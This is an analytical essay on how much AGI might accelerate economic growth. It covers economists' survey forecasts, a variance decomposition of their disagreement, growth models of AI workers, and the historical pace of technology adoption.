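The economists' other forecasts show the kind of world they imagined. Under rapid progress, they expect 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. They expect unemployment of 6%, with 57% of the labour force in care and service jobs. They also expect labour to earn 45% of business-sector output, compared with about 55% in 2025.

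These are large changes, but human work still matters a great deal in this economy. People would be unlikely to keep earning 45% of output if firms could use unlimited machines to do any job for the same money or less. So the economists must be assuming that something prevents this. Perhaps firms are slow to adopt the machines, there aren't enough machines, or people move into work that machines can't do or that customers don't want machines to do.

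Karger and colleagues used a language model to tag the reasons in the economists' written explanations and count how often each came up, and they checked its list of reasons by hand. The most common reason economists gave for expecting transformative AI to raise growth only modestly was slow and uneven adoption, which they usually compared with the adoption of electrification, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, falling immigration, and limits on energy, chips and data centres.

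AI's effect on productivity and the historical growth record were also among the most common themes across all their explanations of GDP forecasts. The historical record was the superforecasters' main reason. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that some economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

Several of these reasons would matter much less under full AGI. An ageing population and low immigration slow growth by leaving the economy short of workers. If machines could do every job at the price of human labour, and firms could get enough of them, that shortage would hardly matter. Another worry is that rapid progress might cause a mass exit from the workforce and lower GDP, but people leaving work reduces output only if nothing can replace them. Shortages of energy and chips could still slow growth, because they limit the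 number of machines.

Some of the low forecasts reflect the possibility of disaster. One economist thought that under rapid progress humanity might lose control of AI, which would destroy most of civilisation and reduce growth to zero. Others mentioned war and social collapse. These possibilities lower the bottom of the economists' range, but they are very different from the ordinary growth that Cowen and Karpathy expect.

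At the other extreme, the Forecasting Research Institute looked at the fifth of respondents with the highest unconditional forecasts for 2030. Many of them expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh everything else. Some argued that US GDP might stop being a useful measure because it is unclear whether it would include an economy in outer space.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

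In 2025, Cunningham argued that forecasters largely agreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy but disagreed about whether it was coming. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite from their survey, that forecasters disagree mainly about the economic effects.

They based this on the variance of the growth forecasts, a standard measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. For each economist, they fitted a bell curve to the low, middle and high forecasts. They then pooled the curves and split the total variance into four parts. For growth to 2030, the result was:

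| | Within a scenario | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists | 16.1% | 0.3% |

About 84% of the variance, shown in the first row, comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts, so it has no bearing on the dispute. The relevant figures are in the second row, where disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario makes up 16.1% of the variance and disagreement about which scenario will happen makes up 0.3%. For the late 2040s, the figures are 19.4% and 0.3%.

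The growth forecasts themselves almost guarantee the 0.3%, so it is weaker evidence against Cunningham than it looks. Disagreement about the odds of rapid progress barely affects growth forecasts unless the forecasters think rapid progress would make a big difference to growth. Suppose one economist puts the chance of rapid progress at 7% and another at 20%, roughly the range of the middle half of the group. Their overall growth forecasts will differ by only 0.13 points if both believe rapid progress would add one point to growth, but by 3.5 points if both believe it would add 27 points, taking growth to about 30%.

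In the survey, average growth differs by about one percentage point between rapid progress and the alternative. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress and *d* is this difference, the variance between the two scenarios is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². With *p* = 0.14 and *d* = 1, this is 0.12, or about 5% of the total variance of 2.23, which matches the share in the table.

Disagreement about effects contributes about 54 times as much variance as disagreement about odds. Because the formula squares the gap, the gap would have to be about seven times larger, or seven points, for the two contributions to be equal, if everything else stayed the same. Most people who expect explosive growth from AGI have a much larger gap in mind.

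The same thing happens in the researchers' own illustration of the method, which uses two invented forecasters. The first expects growth of 8% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, and puts the chance of rapid progress at 40%. The second expects 6% and 2.4%, and puts the chance at 10%. Their disagreement about the odds accounts for 11% of the variance, and their disagreement about effects accounts for only 3%.

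A smaller problem is how the researchers grouped the scenarios. They asked for low and high forecasts only for rapid progress and for the unconditional case, so they had to merge slow and moderate progress into one scenario. The middle half of economists' estimates of the odds of slow progress ran from about 17% to 60%. When two economists agree on the odds of rapid progress but disagree on the odds of slow and moderate progress, the method counts this as disagreement about economics. A rough calculation suggests that this miscounting accounts for about 2 of the 16.1 percentage points, which isn't enough to change the result.

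Two economists who both assume rapid progress may also be picturing different AI, and the method would again count this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but think the effect is small, because the written explanations suggest that most people understood the scenarios similarly.

Simpler evidence, which doesn't depend on splitting up variance, also supports their view. Economists who gave rapid progress above-median odds predicted only slightly higher growth than the rest. The AI experts gave it almost the same chance as the economists did, 16.1% compared with 14.0%, but if it happened they expected growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s, nearly two points more than the economists expected. That gap clearly comes from disagreement about what AI would do to the economy, or about how far AI would advance after 2030, and hardly at all from disagreement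 about the odds of rapid progress by 2030.

Cunningham's claim seems wrong about the people in this survey, most of whom expected growth below 4% even when told to assume AI that beats humans at most tasks. But the 0.3% follows from that low expectation, so it isn't independent evidence for it. The survey is also a poor test of Cunningham's claim about the wider debate, because few people who expect growth of 30% took part. Definitions matter more in that debate. Cowen and Karpathy mean very different things by AGI, so some of their disagreement with their critics is about the AI.

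### What the medians leave out

A median forecast can hide a small chance of explosive growth. Suppose a forecaster sees a 14% chance that AI will raise growth to 30% and an 86% chance that growth will be 2.3%. Her median forecast is 2.3%, because that is the more likely outcome, but her mean forecast is 6.2%. If she reported only the median, she would seem to expect AI to do nothing. So a near-trend median, like Cowen's central forecast, doesn't prove that the forecaster has ruled out explosive growth.

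This can't explain the economists' forecasts for rapid progress, though, because those already assume that the unlikely scenario has happened. In their pooled forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid progress, there is only a 10% chance of growth above about 8.4%. Combined with the 14% odds of rapid progress, this implies a very small chance of 30% growth.

The AI experts' forecasts varied more than the economists'. Under rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% growth or more for the late 2040s, and a quarter gave a high forecast of about 16% or more. Only a quarter of the economists gave a central forecast of 4.5% or more. A minority of the AI experts therefore expect growth well outside the historical record in this scenario, and the group's median of 5.3% doesn't reflect their view.

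Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% in the pooled forecasts so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. The top tenth of the AI experts' pooled forecasts reaches this cap. The cap doesn't affect the medians, but it does affect the dispute with Cunningham. Without it, economists and AI experts would disagree more about the effects of rapid progress. The gap between scenarios would also widen, so disagreement about the odds of each scenario would matter more. It isn't obvious which source of disagreement would grow more.

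The survey's design may also have kept the forecasts low. It displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Someone who has just seen a chart of American growth since 1980 may well think 3.5% is a bold forecast. This matters most for the rapid scenario, where the past is least likely to be a good guide. Respondents also saw the average probabilities from an earlier panel of experts. The economists' average for moderate progress was 47.4%, close to the panel's 47.9%, but they gave rapid progress 14.0%, compared with the panel's 22.3%.

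Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who answer monthly questions about AI, also took a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. The median economist on the panel put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, twice the median in the main survey. Even so, the panel's economists gave the same unconditional forecast for growth to 2030 as those in the main survey, 2.5%. Their forecast under rapid progress was slightly lower than the main survey's, at 3.0%, but for the late 2040s it was higher, at 4.0%. Computer scientists on the panel expected 5.5% for the same years.

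The panel suggests that economists can come to see rapid progress as much more likely without expecting much more growth this decade. It doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the respondents were different people.

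## Why growth models predict a sharp acceleration from AGI

It is hard to get the surveyed economists' 3.5% growth from standard growth models once machines can replace workers. In these models, each new machine adds less than the last unless there are more people to run it, and AGI would remove that limit.

### What extra workers do to output

Economists often describe an economy with the Cobb-Douglas production function:

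Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is total factor productivity. The exponents are the income shares of capital and labour. They add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

Cunningham treats AGI as extra labor. If the number of workers doubles while capital and technology stay the same, output rises by about 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)). His draft mistakenly says GDP would rise by a third. Output doesn't double at first because the new workers have to share the existing machines and buildings. But a richer economy invests more, and once capital has doubled too, output will have doubled.

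### A hundred million AI workers

Cunningham starts with 100 million AI workers, each as productive as a person. That is roughly the number of high-end AI chips he expects to exist in 2030, although it is very uncertain how many workers one chip could run. He assumes the number of workers doubles every year, which he considers a conservative extrapolation of current trends. For simplicity, he also assumes they are all in the United States.

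The US labour force is about 165 million people. Adding 100 million AI workers overnight would raise output by 37% before any doubling began. The table shows what would happen in the following years. In the last column, capital also grows, assuming it starts at three times yearly output, people invest a fifth of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Year | AI workers (millions) | All workers (millions) | Growth with capital fixed | Growth with new investment |
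|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 365 | 24% | 25% |
| 2 | 400 | 565 | 34% | 36% |
| 3 | 800 | 965 | 43% | 47% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,765 | 50% | 56% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,365 | 54% | 64% |

Growth starts below 59% because the number of human workers doesn't double, so the combined workforce grows by only 38% in the first year. Cunningham expects GDP to be roughly doubling every year "pretty soon", but on these assumptions growth would reach about 90% only in the tenth year. By then there would be 100 billion AI workers, and shortages of chips and energy would probably have stopped the process long before. His argument holds without ten years of this growth, because even the growth rate in the first row is about ten times the trend.

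The starting number of AI workers matters less than its doubling. Starting with 1 million instead of 100 million would delay the economy's arrival at the first row by less than seven years. If the number stayed at 100 million permanently, the economy would get a one-time gain, with output 61% larger once capital had caught up. If that gain took 20 years to arrive, it would add about 2.4 percentage points a year to growth, almost five times what Cowen expects from AI.

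The calculation leaves out faster research, which would raise A. It also leaves out the cost of the chips and robots that the AI workers would require.

### What half a point a year implies

Cunningham's argument can also start from a growth forecast and work back to the number of workers it implies. If AI adds Cowen's half a percentage point to annual growth and takes 20 years to spread through the economy, the total gain is only about 10%. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the US could get the same gain by adding 17 million workers if capital adjusts, or 27 million if it doesn't. So someone who expects half a point from human-level AI is in effect expecting it to raise output after two decades by no more than 27 million extra workers would.

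An estimate of 10% is reasonable for AI like o3, which Cowen calls AGI, and is well above the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection. It is much harder to defend for AI that can do any job. AI workers would have to stay scarce or expensive, perhaps because chips and electricity do, or adoption would have to take far longer than 20 years, making the 10% only part of the eventual gain. Otherwise, regulation would have to keep AI out of most jobs, or something unrelated, such as an ageing population, would have to cancel much of the gain.

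Someone could also believe that AI will keep failing at important tasks. Cunningham replies that an economy held back by such tasks is still a pre-AGI economy. That is true by his definition, but it makes his claim narrower than it first appears, because the claim doesn't cover growth in a world where AI can do 95% of jobs.

When Cunningham worked at OpenAI, he used to object that firms can already hire people over the internet from anywhere in the world, yet this makes up only a small share of the economy. If remote labour were so valuable, firms would presumably buy more of it. He now thinks the share is small because of the quality of the labour on offer, since many people do their jobs entirely online and earn a lot. This seems right, but it only answers the objection for work that people can do remotely.

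He also considers the possibility that people will always pay extra for a human teacher or therapist. He answers that this would affect how much income goes to workers, while the output of everything else would keep doubling. He adds that for 200 years people have been replacing the local tailor and musician with factory clothes and recordings. Baumol's cost disease is a problem for the first answer, because if most spending moved to human services, GDP could grow slowly even while the output of machine-made goods grew very fast.

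### When someone has to pay for the AI workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put a price on AI workers. They use a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour share of 0.7 and no technological progress. Society invests a share *s* of its output and divides the money between AI workers and ordinary capital. They find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

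With 20% of output going to investment, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker would cost almost exactly that. They start from a rough guess that the human brain does 10^15 operations a second and work out what that much computing costs on Nvidia's H100 chip.

Their estimate of $15,000 per AI worker looks too low, even on their own figures. They assume the chip does about 1.6 × 10^15 useful operations a second, so an AI worker would need about 0.625 of a chip. A chip costs $60,000 in their example, including three years of electricity, so each worker would cost about $37,500. The $15,000 figure is closer to the cost of running an AI worker for one year.

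The same model gives a growth rate for any cost. The figures below don't subtract depreciation, the yearly loss from wear and ageing.

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth when investing 20% of output | Growth when investing 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| $37,500 | 16% | 32% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% |
| $500,000 | 2.6% | 5% |

Depreciation matters a lot because computers last only a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if machines lost 30% of their value each year, society would have to invest about 40% of output to get explosive growth, but they point out that some East Asian countries have saved that much. At the lower growth rates in the table, depreciation could wipe out the gain.

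The correction to $37,500 is less important than it looks, because Erdil and Besiroglu expect computing prices to keep halving about every two and a half years. That would bring the cost down to $15,000 in a little over three years. Uncertainty about how much computation the brain does matters more. They acknowledge that if the brain does ten times as many operations as they guess, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

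They also leave out the cost of robots, though they mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, growth would fall to about 6% before depreciation. Many AI workers wouldn't need a body, and robots may get much cheaper, but growth through physical work is clearly more expensive than growth through work that only needs a chip.

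So AI could be cheap enough to count as full AGI and still be too expensive for explosive growth. A $150,000 AI worker that lasts three years costs $50,000 a year, which is less than many Americans earn. Firms would have good reason to buy it, but the economy couldn't build such workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that AI could speed up research, and that it could take over so many tasks at once that a one-time rise in the level of output would look like explosive growth for a while. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, which is cautious given how strongly their models point towards acceleration.

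### Growth of 18% in a model with full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats AI workers as a kind of capital. It divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing each one needs. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises steadily. In the business-as-usual case, some harder tasks always remain for people, and output grows by about 2% a year. In the main AGI case, machines can do every task after 20 years.

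Before that point, adding machines brings diminishing returns, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Afterwards, the production function becomes:

Y = A × (K + L)

Machines and people are now interchangeable, so the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. Korinek and Suh show that the long-run growth rate is then:

growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η

The yearly output from one unit of capital, A, is set at 0.5. The rate at which people discount the future, ρ, is 0.04, and depreciation, δ, is 0.1. The strength of people's preference for steady consumption over having less now and more later, η, is set at 2. The growth rate is then (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18, or 18% a year. Wages collapse as the economy approaches this rate, since a worker can't be paid more than it costs to use a machine that could do the same job.

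The 18% growth rate depends on a large rise in saving, to 56% of output by Korinek and Suh's formula. Growth in this economy is the saving rate times A, minus depreciation. If people saved 25%, it would be 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 2.5% a year. Before AGI, growing by 2% a year in the same model also takes a saving rate of about 25%. So with these numbers, full AGI would hardly raise long-run growth unless people saved more.

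People probably would save more, because capital would earn 40% a year after depreciation. More of the economy's income would also go to owners of capital, who tend to save more than workers do. But raising the saving rate from 25% to 56% would be a very large change, and it would leave less than half of output for consumption.

The 2.5% figure also depends on technology standing still. If AGI raised A from 0.5 to 0.6, growth with 25% saving would double to 5%. Near-trend growth in this model therefore requires both ordinary saving and little technological progress, which is an odd combination in a world with AGI. Korinek and Suh also consider an economy where production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and growth eventually stops.

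### Fast growth before AI can do every job

In some models, growth accelerates long before AI can do everything. *GATE* (2025) describes one from Epoch AI in which investment pays for chips and better algorithms, the added computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth in the model can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

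To slow growth in the model, they then assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how far automation will go, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho don't treat these results as forecasts and consider the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Much of the speed comes from the model's assumption that a benevolent planner decides how much the world invests. In 2025 the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI, which is about 24% of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners committed to their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho suspect that the world is underinvesting, but they accept that investors may see problems that the model leaves out, such as the difficulty of automating physical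 work.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, look only as far as 2030 and only at cognitive work. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios:

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, at less than half the cost, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. That growth rate is close to Korinek and Suh's 18%, even though this AI falls well short of knowledge-work AGI.

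The 15%, though, is the growth rate at the end of a sudden rise, which is where the model's projection ends. If the total gain stopped at 32% and took 20 years, it would add only 1.4 percentage points a year. That 32% is still larger than the 19% that Jones calculated elsewhere for automating *all* cognitive labour. In the newer model, displaced workers can move to other jobs and firms add a lot of capital, which accounts for roughly half of the extra output. Faster research contributes very little by 2030.

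### AGI with few AI workers

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, AI agents can fully replace workers and researchers, and each is at least as productive as a person. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities.

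Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year and Agent World by 5.8%. A few runs with very fast growth pulled up Agent World's average, but its median was 4.6%, close to the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's, but at the median growth rates it would be only about 1.65 times the size.

This is a surprisingly mild result for a model in which AI can replace anyone, firms adopt it without friction, and nothing goes wrong with safety. The main reason is that many runs have few agents. Sytsma varied the number of agents that a unit of computing power can support by a factor of 1,000, and the share of GDP spent on computing hardware from 0.3% to 10%. Some runs ended with less than a tenth as many agents as humans, and others with thousands of times more. These two inputs were among the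 best predictors of how far Agent World pulled ahead. In about 2% of runs, it grew more slowly than Tool World.

The percentages show how often an outcome occurred in the model, not its real-world probability. Sytsma describes the number of agents per unit of computing as highly speculative, and a different range would have given a different median.

### Why the models disagree

All these models let machines replace workers in at least some tasks, but they differ in how much society invests and which years the growth figure covers.

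| Model | What AI can do | Investment | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Any job, for $15,000 per AI worker | 20% of output | 30%, long run |
| *GATE*, default settings | 30% of tasks | 24% of world output on AI at the start | Above 20%, at that point |
| Korinek and Suh | Every task | 56% of output | 18%, long run |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Almost half of cognitive work | Rises with the return on capital | 15%, in 2030 |
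| Sytsma, Agent World | Any job | 0.3% to 10% of output on computing hardware | 5.8% on average, 2025–2045 |

Differences in what AI can do explain little of the spread in these figures. The lowest comes from a model in which AI can do every job, and two of the higher ones come from models in which it can't. The number of AI workers, which depends on how much people invest and how much each worker costs, is a better explanation. GATE's planner invests more than twice as large a share of output in AI as Sytsma's highest-investment run does in computing hardware.

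The two figures also cover different years. Sytsma's average includes the early years, when agents are still rare, while Korinek and Suh's 18% applies only after two decades of automation. An economy that grew by 2% a year for ten years and then by 18% a year for ten would average about 10% over the twenty years.

The models also differ in how easily one task can replace another. GATE and the Anthropic Institute's paper both use an elasticity of substitution of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so the tasks that AI can't do limit total output. With full automation, the elasticity no longer matters because AI can do every task.

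These models give strong reason to doubt that growth would stay on trend once full AGI is cheap and plentiful, but much weaker reason to doubt it in the first years after AGI is built. Even if AI could do every job, ordinary saving and expensive AI workers could keep growth fairly low for a while. Growth would be hard to keep low for decades, though, if computing kept getting cheaper. At the rate of decline Erdil and Besiroglu assume, an AI worker whose computing costs $500,000 would cost about $31,000 ten years later.

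## How slow adoption delays growth

Firms have taken decades to adopt most major technologies, as the surveyed economists often pointed out, but simple growth models assume that firms will use AI workers as soon as it is profitable. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming available and people using it widely. During the lag, the economy produces less than its potential output, which is what it could produce if everyone fully adopted existing technology.

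### Why factories took decades to electrify

The electric motor is the standard example of slow adoption. In 1899, motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light (David 1990). Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50%. Devine (1983) puts the factory share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

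Factories were slow to adopt electricity even though farsighted engineers already expected it to transform them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay to the old factories, which still worked. Their owners had built them around steam or water power, with heavy shafts and belts carrying the power to the machines, and scrapping them early was unprofitable. Many owners just added motors to the existing equipment, so that each motor turned a shaft for a group of machines.

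The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then do without the overhead shafts and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the factory, and change one section without shutting down the rest. Owners also needed cheap electricity, which became available only after 1914–17, when power companies had built large central stations.

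TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright attribute only part of this speedup to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, industrial wages had risen 50% to 70% faster than prices in a decade, and firms had begun to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

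This history poses a problem for both sides. Anyone who had judged electricity by its first thirty years in factories would have badly underestimated it. But even in the 1920s, TFP in the whole private economy rose by only about 22% in ten years, or 2% a year, because much of the economy improved far more slowly than factories did.

### How long other technologies took

*Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) estimates adoption lags for 25 technologies invented over about two centuries. On average, a country began using a technology 44 years after its invention. The average lag ranges from 121 years for steam and motor ships to 7 for the internet. The seven technologies invented since 1950 have average lags of 7 to 18 years, including 13 for mobile phones and 16 for personal computers.

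Part of this decline may be an illusion, because a technology invented in 1983 could not have shown a 40-year lag by 2013. But lags had been falling since long before that. Comin and Mestieri also describe earlier research which found that the time new products took to reach a quarter of their potential users in the United States fell over the twentieth century.

The 44-year average is a poor guide to AI adoption in the United States. It includes poor countries and very old technologies. For Western countries, Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend gives a lag of only about 10 years for a technology invented in 1983. More importantly, the average measures the time until a country *starts* using a technology. American firms already use AI, so the effect on growth depends on how long they take to use it heavily.

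Comin and Mestieri discuss several reasons why adoption tends to start slowly. Firms may learn about a technology only from others that already use it. Firms also differ in how much they would gain from it and what it would cost them. Much of that cost comes from working out which technology they need and how to fit it into what they already do.

### Investment that the statistics miss

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this learning also distorts productivity figures. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, computers and AI, deliver their full benefits only after firms redesign their processes, train their staff and develop new products. Firms spend a lot on this work, but national accounts record little of it as investment.

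Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off production for a year to reorganise the business around AI. Its output falls by roughly 10% while its recorded inputs stay the same, so its measured productivity falls, because the statistics leave out the value of the reorganisation. Later the firm produces more with the same recorded inputs, and the statistics overstate its productivity growth because they omit that earlier investment. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

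Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, part of the difference may be the value of its reorganised processes and trained staff. This method puts the true level of TFP 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. If so, the official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates.

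An error of that size could hide more than half of the boost that Cowen expects from AI, but it couldn't hide explosive growth. The estimate of the error may also be too high, because investors sometimes overvalue technology firms, and this method could count their optimism as hidden investment.

### A simple model of the lag

Cunningham thinks slow adoption would not prevent rapid growth after AGI. He assumes that each year the economy closes a fixed share of the gap between actual and potential output:

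output this year = last year's output + 3.4% × (potential output this year − last year's output)

The 3.4% corresponds to a half-life of 20 years. If potential output stopped rising, half the gap would close in 20 years and three-quarters in 40. (Cunningham rounds the share to 3.5%, which makes almost no difference.)

He calls this a very conservative reading of the historical evidence, but it matches factory electrification well. With a 20-year half-life, 21% of factory power would still not be electric after 45 years, and Devine's figure implies about 22%. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* provides a looser comparison. It covers about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and finds that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year.

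The table shows how many percentage points AI would add to trend growth in the first five years. The third case assumes Cunningham's 100 million AI workers, doubling every year, and a fixed stock of other capital.

| Potential output | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises once, by 15% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rises 10% every year | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
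| Follows the number of AI workers | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 17 |
| Doubles every year | 3 | 10 | 21 | 36 | 55 |

A one-time gain of 15% in potential output at first adds Cowen's half a percentage point to annual growth, but only about a quarter of a point by the twentieth year. To add an average of half a point a year over those 20 years, AI would have to raise potential output by about 21%, which is close to the 19% that Jones calculates for automating all cognitive labour. So Cowen's forecast is roughly right if AI takes over all cognitive work, firms adopt it as slowly as they adopted electric motors, and nothing else changes, which means that AI doesn't speed up invention much.

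If potential output rises 10% every year, AI's effect on growth is easy to miss at first, because an extra 0.3 or 0.7 percentage points could be normal variation. But AI would be adding 4 points by the tenth year and 7.6 by the twentieth, and its contribution would keep rising toward 10.

Cunningham assumes that potential output doubles every year. Actual output is then 2.9 times its starting level after five years, which fits his description of "well above 2X". He says it would roughly double every year from then on, which is a little early, since growth is 72% in the sixth year and 84% in the seventh. In the long run, actual output stays below 7% of potential, which puts it only about four years behind because potential doubles every year.

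At first, his 100 million AI workers would not double potential output every year. If potential output instead rises in line with the number of AI workers, growth is much slower but still far outside the historical range by the fifth year.

Slower adoption would not keep growth near its trend if potential output doubled every year. The adoption half-life would have to be more than 4,000 years to keep AI's contribution to growth in the fifth year below half a percentage point. If potential output rose 10% a year instead, the half-life would have to be more than 80 years.

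The model has a weakness, though. When potential output is 32 times its starting level, closing 3.4% of the gap in a single year means adding output equal to more than half of the existing economy. Firms may not be able to reorganise that much faster just because there is more for them to adopt.

One alternative is to measure the gap between potential and actual output in doublings. In the fifth year of Cunningham's case, the gap would be about 4.7 doublings. Closing 3.4% of it would raise output by 0.16 of a doubling, or about 12%, instead of 55%. AI would add about 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 percentage points to growth in the first five years, and growth would pass 30% in about the fourteenth year instead of the fourth. The one-time gain and the 10% case would barely change.

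Slow adoption might delay explosive growth by more than a decade, which is long enough to matter for forecasts of the 2030s. Growth would still eventually accelerate as long as potential output kept rising quickly.

Adoption has also tended to start more slowly than either version assumes. With a 20-year half-life, about 40% of factory power would have been electric fifteen years after the first factory motor, but the actual share was under 5%. If AI followed the same pattern, growth would be lower than in the table for the first years, and the later catch-up would be faster.

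### How much firms use AI now

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) charted the results up to 22 October 2026 with the help of an AI model. Among firms with at least 250 workers, 40.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 workers.

In September 2025 the figure for the largest firms was only about 13%. But the Bureau was then asking about AI used to produce goods or services, and in November 2025 it broadened the question to any business function, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much AI use grew.

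Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it understates the share of people who work at one. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of Census research, reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. About two-thirds of the firms using AI mainly used it to help workers with their tasks, and only 2% reported that it had reduced jobs.

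Other surveys find much higher adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had taken part in the bank's training programme, 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024 (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Businesses that choose to join such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most small firms.

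These percentages are a poor guide to growth because a firm counts as a user whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. Comin and Mestieri criticise older research on diffusion for the same reason. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of the businesses using AI had fully built it into their core operations. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Their staff, particularly programmers, may use it much more.

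Nine in ten of these executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. That output gain is a bit under 0.3 percentage points a year, so they are even more cautious than Cowen.

These numbers don't prove that AGI would spread slowly too, because light use has two possible causes. Firms may be slow to adopt something useful, or the AI may not yet be good enough for most of their work. Only slow adoption is a diffusion lag. If the AI isn't good enough, potential output hasn't risen much yet, and a better model could change that quickly.

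### Whether AI workers would spread faster

Factory owners had to wait for buildings and machinery to wear out, but an AI that can do any remote job could, like Patel's skilled immigrants, start work using the email, documents and software a firm already has. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own theory supports this, because by their account a new technology would raise output immediately if firms didn't have to change their processes to use it. An AI that could start work like a new employee would nearly meet that condition.

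Spending on AI has grown faster than some forecasters expected. In 2023, Erdil thought the leading AI companies would need about ten years to reach revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion a year. In his 2025 podcast, he and Barnett discussed how this had been too pessimistic, and Erdil thought five or six years was plausible. This is evidence of rapid adoption, but from a small base, since even $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of US GDP.

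Perhaps the best reason to think that AI workers would still spread slowly is that hiring them into an unchanged firm might bring only a small part of the gain. An AI accountant in an ordinary accounts department saves a salary, much as an electric motor attached to a factory's old shafts saved some coal. The larger gain would come from redesigning the firm around thousands of cheap workers who can work around the clock. Managers would have to work out how to do that, and some would get it wrong.

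Trust is another obstacle. A flaw in an AI model could appear in every copy at once, whereas a bad accountant is only one employee. Firms and their insurers would therefore want to see a long record of reliable work before adopting AI. AIs could build up part of that record quickly by doing millions of test jobs. But for work whose mistakes take years to surface, such as lending or designing bridges, firms may have to wait. They would also have to settle who pays when an AI makes an expensive mistake, and comply with any laws that require a human to do the job.

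These problems would slow existing firms more than new ones. A start-up could employ AIs from its first day, with no old processes to change, and take customers from firms that were still deciding whether to use AI. It would still need to win customers' trust and, for anything physical, to have ordinary buildings and machines. So a half-life well below 20 years seems likely for work done at a computer, but much less certain for medicine or construction.

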